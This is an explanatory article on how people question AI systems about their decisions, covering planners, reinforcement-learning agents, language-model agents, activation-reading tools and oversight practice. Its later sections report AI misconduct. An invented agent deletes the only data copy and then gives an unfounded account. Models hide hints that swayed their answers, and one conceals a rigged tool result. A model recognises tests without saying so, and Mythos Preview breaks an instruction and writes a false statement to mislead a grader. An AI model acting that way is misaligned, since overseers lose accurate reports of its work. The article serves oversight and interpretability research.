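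Xuan and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in 70- to 90-minute interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. A model had given a credit card customer a score of 31, and he needed 50 for a higher limit. Participants saw three explanations one at a time:

- local feature importance, which is a feature attribution for this customer
- a counterfactual with the smallest changes that would raise the score enough
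- curves that showed how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same

The nine participants mostly read each explanation correctly. But they rarely realised when a question went beyond what the explanation showed, and they made assumptions to answer it. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four used the contributions to work out which way a feature should change.

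Such guesses are sometimes right, which makes them hard to unlearn. In the motor example, temperature contributes the most, and changing it clears the alert. If the constant in the formula were −3.5 instead of −2, steadying the current would be enough to clear the alert, even though temperature would still contribute three times as much.

Giving participants more explanations didn't reliably help. When they saw all three together, they tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. They then talked to a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation but never said why the first explanation couldn't answer it. After reading about feature importance, one participant still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

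Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a system that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it can't, the system explains why, then presents another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature importance or the curves, under one of three conditions:

- the explanation alone, with a short note on what it shows
- the explanation and a chatbot that named its limits when a question went beyond them
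- the explanation and the full system, which named the limit and then supplied another explanation

The chatbot groups asked at least five questions about each of two customers. Everyone then took a test, without a chatbot, about two new customers. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limit named | Limit named, other explanation supplied |
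|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the explanation (feature importance) | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Beyond the explanation (curves) | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Within the explanation (feature importance) | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating the explanation's limit corrected some of the mistakes, and supplying another explanation as well corrected more. People also got better at the questions the explanation could answer, so the improvement wasn't due to greater caution alone. Even with the full system, they drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the questions that went beyond the explanation. The paper reports overall accuracy with feature importance as 49.3 per cent for the explanation alone and 76.0 for the full system, but its results on the four questions within the explanation and the six beyond it should give 44.3 and 71.6. The order of the conditions is the same either way.

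Comparing the chatbots with the explanation alone somewhat overstates their benefit, because chatbot users spent about six minutes longer on the study and were asked to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. Both chatbot groups got those instructions, so the instructions don't explain the difference between the two groups. No group in the online study got another explanation without being told about the limit. The evidence that this doesn't work comes only from the nine interviews, so it is uncertain how much naming the limit adds once people have the right explanation. The participants were also laypeople judging credit scores, whereas an operator who sees the same kind of alert every week may learn its limits from experience.

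The approach would also work for the motor alert. If the operator hears the two contributions and asks, "So I should steady the current?", the system could reply: "The contributions don't show what would clear the alert. If only the current steadied, the fault probability would be 0.73 and the alert would stay on. If only the temperature returned to normal, the probability would be 0.27 and the alert would clear."

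## Answering questions about a machine's plan or behaviour

The motor alert came from one calculation on two readings, so the system could explain it by repeating the calculation with different readings. Repeating a calculation won't explain why the vehicle has left its survey line, because the vehicle is partway through a sequence of actions. It may be surfacing now so that it can do a later survey, or because a rule forbids what the operator expected it to do. The evidence also changes while she asks questions, and some of them are about the future, such as where the vehicle will surface.

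*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person may first ask what it is doing, a question that hardly arises with a classifier, because everyone already knows its task. The person may then ask how a drink from the pantry will be cold, and the robot can answer that it will add ice. If the person asks "Why?", they may mean "How come?" or "What for?" The answer to "How come?" is a cause, such as that the person's brother drank the cold one that morning. The answer to "What for?" is a purpose, such as having a cold drink to take out later. Sakai and Nagai consider the purpose particularly important. If the underwater vehicle surfaces, a feature attribution could give the operator only the cause, which may be that its position error passed 15 metres,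 and not the purpose, which is to have accurate positions for the next survey.

### An expert's account, checked against the mission

An early version of MIRIAM, a chat system for underwater vehicles, could report what a vehicle was doing but couldn't yet explain why. *MIRIAM* describes this version, which kept the mission plan, the vehicle's status and mission reports in a database. After asking about one survey, a user could type "What about Survey1?" and get the same information for Survey1.

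Chiyah Garcia and colleagues added reasons with the decision tree based on an expert's spoken commentary. When the system checks the tree against the mission so far, it works out which reasons are possible and how probable each one is, then fills in a sentence template. The wording depends on the probability:

- **high confidence:** above 80 per cent
- **medium confidence:** 40 to 80 per cent
- **low confidence:** below 40 per cent

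The sample chat gives two medium-confidence reasons, a GPS fix and a move to the safe depth of 5 metres, but new evidence could leave a single high-confidence one. As an example with invented figures, suppose the vehicle is at 12 metres when the user first asks, and each reason has a probability of 50 per cent. The vehicle then climbs past 5 metres. It would always do this for a GPS fix, but when heading for its safe depth it overshoots only once in 20 climbs. The probability of a GPS fix is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 95 per cent.

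This high confidence depends on the tree having no other reason that fits. Suppose the expert had also mentioned a faulty depth sensor, which would carry the vehicle past 5 metres too. If the fault starts at 10 per cent and the other two reasons at 45 each, the same climb raises the fault to 17 per cent and leaves the GPS fix at 79, which is only medium confidence. The confidence label is therefore relative to the reasons the expert thought of, and the operator can't tell from it whether the real reason is missing.

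Follow-up questions add to the uncertainty. In the sample chat, the user next asks why the vehicle is doing a GPS fix. The system replies, with medium confidence, that a fix at the start of the survey improves the quality of the data. If the fix has a probability of 82 per cent, and the stated purpose has a probability of 45 per cent given a fix, the chance that both are right is 37 per cent. The operator would have seen "high" and then "medium", although confidence in the whole account should be "low".

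In a second sample chat, the system answers a why-not question. The user asks why the vehicle hasn't taken a GPS fix for some time, and the system replies with high confidence that the vehicle isn't allowed to take one on the way to its next waypoint. The user learns which constraint is responsible, but not what would happen if someone lifted it.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left user tests for later. They had heard informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might make people less confident in the system, and they hadn't decided whether the system should list every possible reason or only the most certain ones. For an operator deciding whether to abandon a mission, an unlikely fault can matter more than a likely GPS fix, so a cut-off based on probability alone would be unsafe.

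The tree models an expert's account, not the vehicle's code, so it can also go out of date. If an engineer changes the position-error limit from 15 metres to 10, the tree will keep giving the old limit until someone updates it.

### Asking the planner for another plan

When software makes the plan, a system can answer "why not?" questions by having the same software plan again. For example, a vehicle might have to survey areas A and B, with a plan that starts with A and uses 80 per cent of the battery. If the operator asks, "Why not B first?", the software can make a new plan that starts with B.

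1. The system turns the question into a constraint, which is that the vehicle must finish B before it starts A.
2. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planner's model and runs the planner.
3. The planner finds no plan that obeys all the rules.
4. The system relaxes the rules one at a time to see which of them is responsible. One rule requires a 10 per cent battery reserve. When the system lowers it to 5 per cent, the planner finds a plan with B first that uses 95 per cent of the battery.
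5. The system compares the two plans: "Surveying B first would use 95 per cent of the battery and break the 10 per cent reserve rule. A 5 per cent reserve would allow it, but it would use 15 points more energy than the current plan."

The operator now knows which rule blocks her alternative and how much battery that alternative would use. She may decide that it isn't worth 15 points of battery, or that B is urgent enough to ask for permission to use the reserve.

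*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) formalises the first part of this method. Adding the constraint φ to the planner's model Π gives a restricted model, Π × φ, and every plan for it is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. A follow-up question adds another constraint, giving (Π × φ₁) × φ₂. The user can also return to an earlier model and add a different constraint, so the conversation forms a tree of hypothetical plans. The interface shows the old and new plans side by side and colours the actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

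*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) includes a step that checks each new plan against the original model, because users won't accept an explanation from a model they haven't verified. The plan that uses 95 per cent of the battery would fail this check because lowering the reserve allows plans that the original model forbids, which adding a constraint can't do. A system that relaxes rules to explain them therefore has to mark the resulting plan as forbidden, so that nobody carries it out by mistake.

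To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers could express 151 as a choice between the plan and an alternative:

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action here, and not that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
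| Why this order? | 10 |
| Why at this time? (three types) | 14 |
| Other questions, including some about the animation | 17 |

The researchers interpreted the most common question as being about why an action was used "rather than not being used", although people probably seldom stated that alternative. If the operator expected the vehicle to surface later, showing a plan with no surfacing at all would not answer the question.

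#### Plans that satisfy only the wording

Even when the constraint matches the question, the planner may satisfy it without answering the question. Cashmore and colleagues give an example in which two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must move two pallets to their shelves. Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and the user asks why he doesn't pick it up. When the system forces him to, the planner has him load the pallet and immediately unload it. Jerry then delivers it, as before. The new plan takes 23.504 time units instead of 20.003, because Tom spends the extra 3.5 units loading and unloading. The user wanted to know what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet, which this comparison doesn't show.

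The vehicle's planner could do the same with a loosely worded constraint. If the vehicle only had to *visit* B first, it could briefly cross the edge of B and then survey A as planned. Cashmore and colleagues suggest searching for further plans until the planner finds one in which the user's action helps achieve a goal, or letting the user rule out such a workaround with a second question. They doubt that a system can guarantee a meaningful plan on the first try.

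Sometimes the most useful answer is that the user's alternative plan would fail. In Krarup and colleagues' version of the warehouse, the user asks why the robot Tom prepares a shelf before picking up the pallet. If Tom picked up the pallet first, both robots would be carrying pallets. A robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet or unload onto an unprepared shelf, so neither could do anything useful again.

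#### Waiting for an answer

The system has to solve a new planning problem for every question. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 problems, such as planning the work of a space station crew. They measured how long the planner took to find its first plan with and without the constraint each question added. The median increase was under four seconds for every problem, but one question added almost two minutes. A delay that long would be acceptable before a mission but not during a three-minute ascent.

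The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Plans may still have existed for these questions, so an operator needs to know whether the planner has shown that no plan exists or has run out of time. In the battery case, the system can give the reserve rule as the reason only if it has shown that every plan with B first uses more than 90 per cent. If the planner ran out of time, a plan with B first that uses, say, 88 per cent may still exist.

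Many of the random questions about harder problems led to better plans. One constraint shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. Planners often settle for a workable plan because finding the best one would take too long, so there may be no good answer to "Why not B first?" If the operator's order is better, the system should say so and offer her the new plan.

### When the operator and the planner assume different things

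The operator may have asked about B because she thinks the reserve is 5 per cent, as it was last year. The shortest useful answer is then "The reserve is now 10 per cent", with no second plan. Krarup and colleagues call this approach model reconciliation, citing a 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues. Model reconciliation looks for the differences between the user's planning model and the planner's that explain why their plans don't match.

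Either model may need correcting. If the operator knows that the current around B has weakened since the planner's last update, starting with B might actually use 85 per cent. The planner should then use her figure, and the reserve rule no longer matters.

To find the differences by itself, the system needs a model of what the operator believes. Krarup and colleagues' method differs from the earlier work mainly in not assuming that the system has one. Their caution fits Moore and Paris's finding that user models are hard to build and often wrong. The method does require the operator and the planner to share a vocabulary for actions and objects. A system could use both methods by showing the comparison first and then asking what reserve the operator had assumed, which would replace much of the guessing about her beliefs.

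### Talking through conflicts between goals

A planner can also answer "why not?" by naming the goals that conflict. In the battery case, the operator wants the vehicle to survey both areas, start with B and keep a 10 per cent reserve. It can't do all three. If dropping any one of these goals would make the other two possible, the three form a minimal conflict. A minimal correction is a set of goals to drop so that the rest become possible, with none dropped unnecessarily. If there are several conflicts, a correction must include at least one goal from each.

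*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model helps people use such explanations. Participants planned a family's afternoon, choosing from 19 activities and other goals that could not all fit. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the combination with the highest total. The 19 goals produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, far too many to read through.

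Sixty-five people chose from fixed questions and got templated answers. The other 66 could type questions or pick from suggestions. For this second group, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) identified the question and the goals it concerned, ordinary software found the conflicts, and the language model put the result into words.

| Average per person | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
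| Share who reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Minutes spent | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions but got more information from them, because a question such as "Can I add any other goals?" made the software check every remaining goal. Their questions led to about 42 checks per person on average. The results mainly show that people liked the conversation more, although the paper refers to "better performance" with the language model.

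In the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. The conversations may have helped those who used them most, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

The language model correctly identified the question and its goals in 91 of the 100 cases the researchers checked. In some of the other cases, it asked for unnecessary clarification. In others, it treated the question as a follow-up and answered without checking the conflicts, which is worse because the user gets a fluent answer that isn't based on any new computation. The researchers didn't measure whether the model summarised the conflicts correctly, so the study can't show how often people received a wrong explanation.

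Participants got quick answers only because the researchers had fixed the goals and computed every conflict in advance. An operator who adds a goal during a mission, such as staying below 20 metres until a ship has passed, would have to wait while the software searched for new conflicts. The participants were laypeople working on a single fictional afternoon scenario, and experts might ask harder questions.

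### Machines without a readable plan

Replanning works because the planner has explicit actions, rules and goals. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) may have none of these. It has a policy, usually a neural network, that maps each situation to an action. The policy outputs only the action, whereas an agent built on a language model can at least offer reasons in words.

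Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour by showing the situation in which it would have done what the user expected. As the agent trains, it learns a world model, which predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action (Pr(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)). They also train a second model on the same experience in reverse order, which predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action that led there (Pr(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ)).

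To explain a surprising action, the system uses the first model to predict the result of the action the user expected. The reverse model then works backwards from that result to an earlier state that suits the expected action. The user sees an image of this state beside an image of the real one. If the images differ only in the position of a stove, that position is probably why the agent didn't take the expected action.

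The researchers tested this with 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so people couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings, and participants had to pick the change from 16 possible answers. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For each snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw an image of what the agent would have needed to see.

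| What had changed | Correct with the extra images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Someone had moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Someone had removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People with the images took no longer and reported less mental effort. The gain is large, but the experiment made the explanations unusually easy to use. The researchers trained the agents in a room whose arrangement never changed, so that any change would confuse them. Participants could therefore find the answer by comparing the image of that arrangement with the real one. An underwater vehicle trained in many different seas might stay on its survey line in thousands of situations. The system would have to choose one to show, and that situation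 might differ from the real one in a dozen ways that don't matter.

A developer can check a generated image by giving it to the policy and seeing whether the policy picks the expected action. This check is useful because the reverse model learns which states tend to come before an action, which isn't quite the same as learning what makes the policy choose it.

The extra images also raised people's trust in the system, although the agent had failed in every scenario. Singh and colleagues hope users could apply what they learn by rearranging the agent's surroundings, but they didn't test this. An operator could rarely do so. She can't change the seabed, for example, but she may be able to send the vehicle somewhere that suits its policy better.

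### Questions with a false premise

All these methods assume that the event in the question happened. If an operator misreads a track and asks why the vehicle is diving when it is actually climbing, a system that accepts her premise will explain a dive that isn't happening.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, tested a version of LLaVA, the open image-and-text model, on five scenes from real driving videos. They asked about each scene twice, once with a correct premise and once with a false one. In one scene, the car goes straight at a green light, and a sign prohibits right turns. When they asked about a right turn, the model gave a wrong answer. It should have corrected the false premise by saying that the car was going straight and that the sign prohibited a right turn.

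The model gave reasonable explanations when the question's premise was true but failed in all five scenes when it was false. Atakishiyev and colleagues relate this to a known weakness of such models, whose answers can depend more on the wording of a question than on the image. Newer models may do better. The 20 people who judged the answers almost always recognised the wrong ones, but they had been told what the car was really doing. An operator with a false belief wouldn't have that information, and an explanation that fits her belief would strengthen it.

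The system can guard against this by checking the premise before it looks for a reason. A system for operators can do this more easily than LLaVA could, because it has the vehicle's heading, depth and commands, while a still image hardly shows which way a car is going. If the operator asks, "Why is it diving?", the system should first check the recent depth readings. It can then reply, "It isn't diving. Both depth sensors show it climbing at 12 metres a minute, and it is coming up for a GPS fix."

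Naming the sensors matters because the operator may be right. If she has just heard from a ship that the vehicle is sinking, answering only "no" would hide a sensor fault, but a reply that includes the sensor evidence lets her dispute it.

Premises about the future or about reasons are harder to check. An operator who asks "Why will it surface near the ship?" assumes a path that the system can only predict, so the answer should give the predicted distance and its uncertainty. An operator who asks "Why is it doing a GPS fix?" assumes that the vehicle is doing one, but MIRIAM first offered the GPS fix as a reason with only medium confidence. If the system answers without repeating that doubt, the dialogue record may store the GPS fix as a fact, and later answers will build on it.

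## Asking a language-model agent about its own actions

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, for example to read files or run commands, and uses each result to choose its next step. If an operator asks why it did something, it replies at once in plain words. But it produces that reply the way it produces all its text, by predicting what fits the conversation so far. The conversation may include the commands it ran, but not the calculations inside the model that led to them.

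*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether a model's explanations of itself are introspection, because the model generates them without any information about how it reached its decision. Asking for an explanation together with a decision may also change the decision. An operator can avoid this by asking afterwards, but the answer is still newly generated text that may not report the cause.

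### Four sources for one answer

In an invented incident, an agent manages the computer that stores the underwater vehicle's survey data. The disk is nearly full, and the operator tells the agent to free some space before the next dive. It deletes a file called "survey7_old", which held the only copy of last week's sonar data. She asks, "Why did you delete that file?" She can look for the answer in four places:

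| Source | What it contains | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | 14:02, list files by size. 14:03, delete survey7_old. | What the agent did and what it didn't check | Why it chose this file |
| Reasoning written at the time | "This is the largest file, and the name suggests an old version." | Which reasons it wrote down before acting | Whether those reasons drove the choice |
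| Account given afterwards | "I deleted it because the archive has a copy." | A claim that the operator can check | Whether the agent had this reason before she asked |
| Measurement of internal activity | At the delete command, a readout that mentions backups and duplicates | What information the model probably held at that moment | Whether that information affected the choice |

The log shows that the agent never opened the archive, so it had no evidence of a copy there. The readout suggests that the model may have treated the file as a duplicate anyway. If so, the later account presents an unchecked assumption as fact.

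The log is the most reliable of the four if the software running the tools writes it. A log written by the agent is just another of the agent's own accounts. Logs can also be too long to read during an incident. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns the record of a run into a structured report and then into a short narrative. Its evaluation compares the narrative with the report and, for some runs, with human annotations of the original record. The annotations are needed because an error in the report would carry over into the narrative, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Even a perfect narrative would tell the operator only what the agent did.

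Rerunning the agent gives better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation. An engineer restores a copy of the system to 14:02, renames the file to "survey7" and lets the agent continue. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the engineer needs several runs with each name. If the agent deletes the file in 18 of 20 runs with "old" in the name and in 3 of 20 without it, the name made a large difference, even if the agent says otherwise. Reruns take too long during an incident, and they are possible afterwards only if the system stored the whole conversation and the state of the disk.

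### How often written reasoning omits the cause

Researchers use the same idea to test models' reasoning on a large scale. They add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with open-weight reasoning models, which write "thinking" text before they answer. It analysed 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

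| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the thinking in about 88 per cent of cases but in the answer in only 33 per cent. An operator who sees only an agent's final message could miss most such influences. The 88 per cent may overstate how often a model admitted the influence in its thinking, because the study counted keywords and would have included cases where a model mentioned the hint but claimed to ignore it.

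*Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between families of models, but in every family, models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters for supervision because an operator's own opinion is a form of social pressure. If she had remarked that survey 7 was probably worthless, the agent might have acted on the remark and given the full disk as its reason. The paper also describes older experiments in which biased prompts distorted a model's reasoning without the model acknowledging them.

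Researchers can also change an agent's reasoning and see whether its answer changes too. In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. But the agent may have used facts from its training to correct the planted error, which an operator would want it to do. It would have no such facts about a file called survey7_old, so its written reasoning may affect its answer more there.

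The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Other models predicted how a model would answer an altered version of a question, with or without reading that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Using the models' written reasoning instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

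Self-explanations are therefore informative on average, which could help an operator build a mental model of an agent over many tasks. They are less dependable for a single case. For example, one model explained its choice in a dilemma about a vehicle and some pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation by choosing to swerve when researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

Asking the agent how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work in which a language model's written confidence was almost no use for predicting whether its answer was correct, even though a simple statistical model could predict this from the language model's internal activity.

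### Checking the reasoning itself

Even if written reasoning omits the cause of an action, a person can still check whether it is sound. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the format makes this easier. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and analysed the results of 125. Each student saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats:

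- ordinary paragraphs
- text that students could step through, with a summary of the problem and coloured variables
- lines of pseudo-code with playback controls
- a graph that linked the quantities in the problem to the result

The researchers used solutions with known errors, so nine of the ten were wrong. Students had to judge whether each one was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, identify the faulty step.

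| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than paragraphs on both accuracy measures, but no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for all three measures, probably by mistake, so the separate comparisons between formats are more reliable.

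The share of faulty steps found is more informative than the share of correct judgements, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90 per cent of them correctly, more than any of the four groups did. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether these formats make people reject sound reasoning.

The interactive formats changed the layout, colours and summary as well as adding controls, so the controls may not explain all of the benefit. Students could move through the steps but couldn't ask questions. The mathematics was also easy for them, and everything they needed was on the screen. But an operator checking an agent's statement that "the name suggests an old version" has to look at the file or the archive, and rearranging the agent's text can't replace that.

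### Questions about a model's internal activity

A language model processes a prompt by computing long lists of numbers called activations. In 2024, researchers trained models to answer plain-language questions about activations, but only for narrow tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out to train models that could answer any such question. They copy activations from one model into the prompt of a second, called an oracle, which is a further-trained copy of the first. A user can then ask the oracle questions such as "What is the model's goal?"

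The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the first model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to give the words just before or after the copied activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models whose secrets they already knew. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. The oracle's training didn't teach it to express doubt, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

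#### Where oracles fail

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on new tasks. In one test, about half of the answers were too vague to be useful. An oracle can also answer correctly by working out the nearby text from the activations, which is no better than reading the conversation. To rule this out, they gave a model mathematics problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then questioned the oracle about the activations at identical phrases in the model's reasoning on both kinds of problem, such as "No, because it's a".

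If the oracle had been reading the model's internal state, it should have answered differently in the two conditions, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that an oracle is a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge. If an operator asks why an agent deleted a file with "old" in its name, an oracle could guess the reason from the name as easily as the operator could.

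*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some poor results to the oracles' tendency to answer "no". In one yes-or-no test, an oracle was right only half the time, but how strongly it favored "yes" over "no" still separated the true "yes" cases from the true "no" cases fairly well. Bauer and colleagues improved the training data, but their oracles still often invent details.

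They also recommend asking the same question several times and keeping only answers on which most attempts agree. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. Requiring at least eight of ten attempts to agree raised this to 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers, but left only 19.4 per cent of the questions with an answer. An operator might accept this if the system indicated when it had no answer. But repeated attempts could still agree on the same wrong answer. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle kept predicting "10" and "12" as the results of quite different sums.

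*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle finds no sign that the agent took the file for a duplicate, the activation may still contain one.

Two other designs produce a fixed readout of the activations before they receive the question. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), one component reduces the activations to a small set of concepts, and another answers questions using only those concepts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first produces a readable text, and a separate model answers from that text alone. The answers to an operator's follow-up questions would then all come from the same readout, which someone could check. A poor readout could still make every answer wrong, and if information were missing from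 it, the operator couldn't tell whether the activation lacked that information or the method had failed to recover it.

#### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score descriptions of activations without knowing the right answer. One model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The score is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, and training improves both models. After training, they recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The descriptions therefore carry information, but individual sentences in them may still be false.

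One of their cases shows why an operator might want such a readout. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, used a code tool on a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how internal features affect an output, supported this account. The operator would have received the right number but a false impression of where it came from.

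In another test, the model's prompt promised a reward for even numbers, although the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because changing the activations it described also changed the output.

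The descriptions still contain many false claims, and training didn't reduce their rate. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the text the model had read, because nobody can look up the correct answer for claims about the model's reasoning.

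*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the method's descriptions of the model's activations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. Anthropic therefore doesn't assume that a model's written reasoning is complete, but it also looks for independent evidence before fully trusting the descriptions. The method may suit investigating a deleted file, but it generates hundreds of tokens, or pieces of text, for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every step of a long run.

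### Agentic interpretability

These methods treat the model as an object to inspect, while *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the model teach people about itself. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model talks with a person over many turns, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. This should improve the person's mental model of the system.

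A language model's picture of the user resembles the user models that Moore and Paris found unreliable, but the model can revise it from the conversation rather than rely on a description written beforehand. After the deletion, the agent might notice that the operator assumes it compares files before removing them. It could then tell her that it relies on names and sizes unless told otherwise. That would help her understand the last action and write the next instruction.

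Kim and colleagues hope that such conversations could also teach people things that models have learned and humans haven't. For example, a chess program could identify the positions a player struggles with and choose puzzles to match. They are arguing for a research direction, and their examples are hypothetical.

Agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool for a model that is uncooperative or successfully deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. They recommend methods that inspect the model directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it explains the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see.

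When they wrote this, they considered severe, overt deception uncommon in advanced models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since described a training run in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead a grader. One case doesn't show how common this is, but if someone had asked that model whether it had followed the instruction, it might only have repeated the false statement.

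Interactive explanations are also hard to evaluate, because they depend partly on the person's replies. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that two people may take different paths through a conversation and reach different interpretations of the same system, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary that others can check. A summary of an incident would need links to the action log, because without them it would only be another after-the-fact account.

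### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers supervise language-model agents every day, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes this work using Sheridan's supervisory control tasks. Developers plan the work, monitor the agent and review the result. If something is wrong, they either send the agent a correction or fix it themselves, then review again. Their follow-up messages add missing details, report errors or clear up misunderstandings. They can do all of this without learning why the agent went wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that oversight begins before the agent acts, when developers configure it and plan the task.

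Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Fifty-seven per cent watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were:

- the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent)
- it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent)
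- it had changed more than they requested (51 per cent)

Only 34 per cent had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers also wanted agents to stop and check with them, especially before changing critical code (65 per cent) or when instructions were ambiguous (57 per cent).

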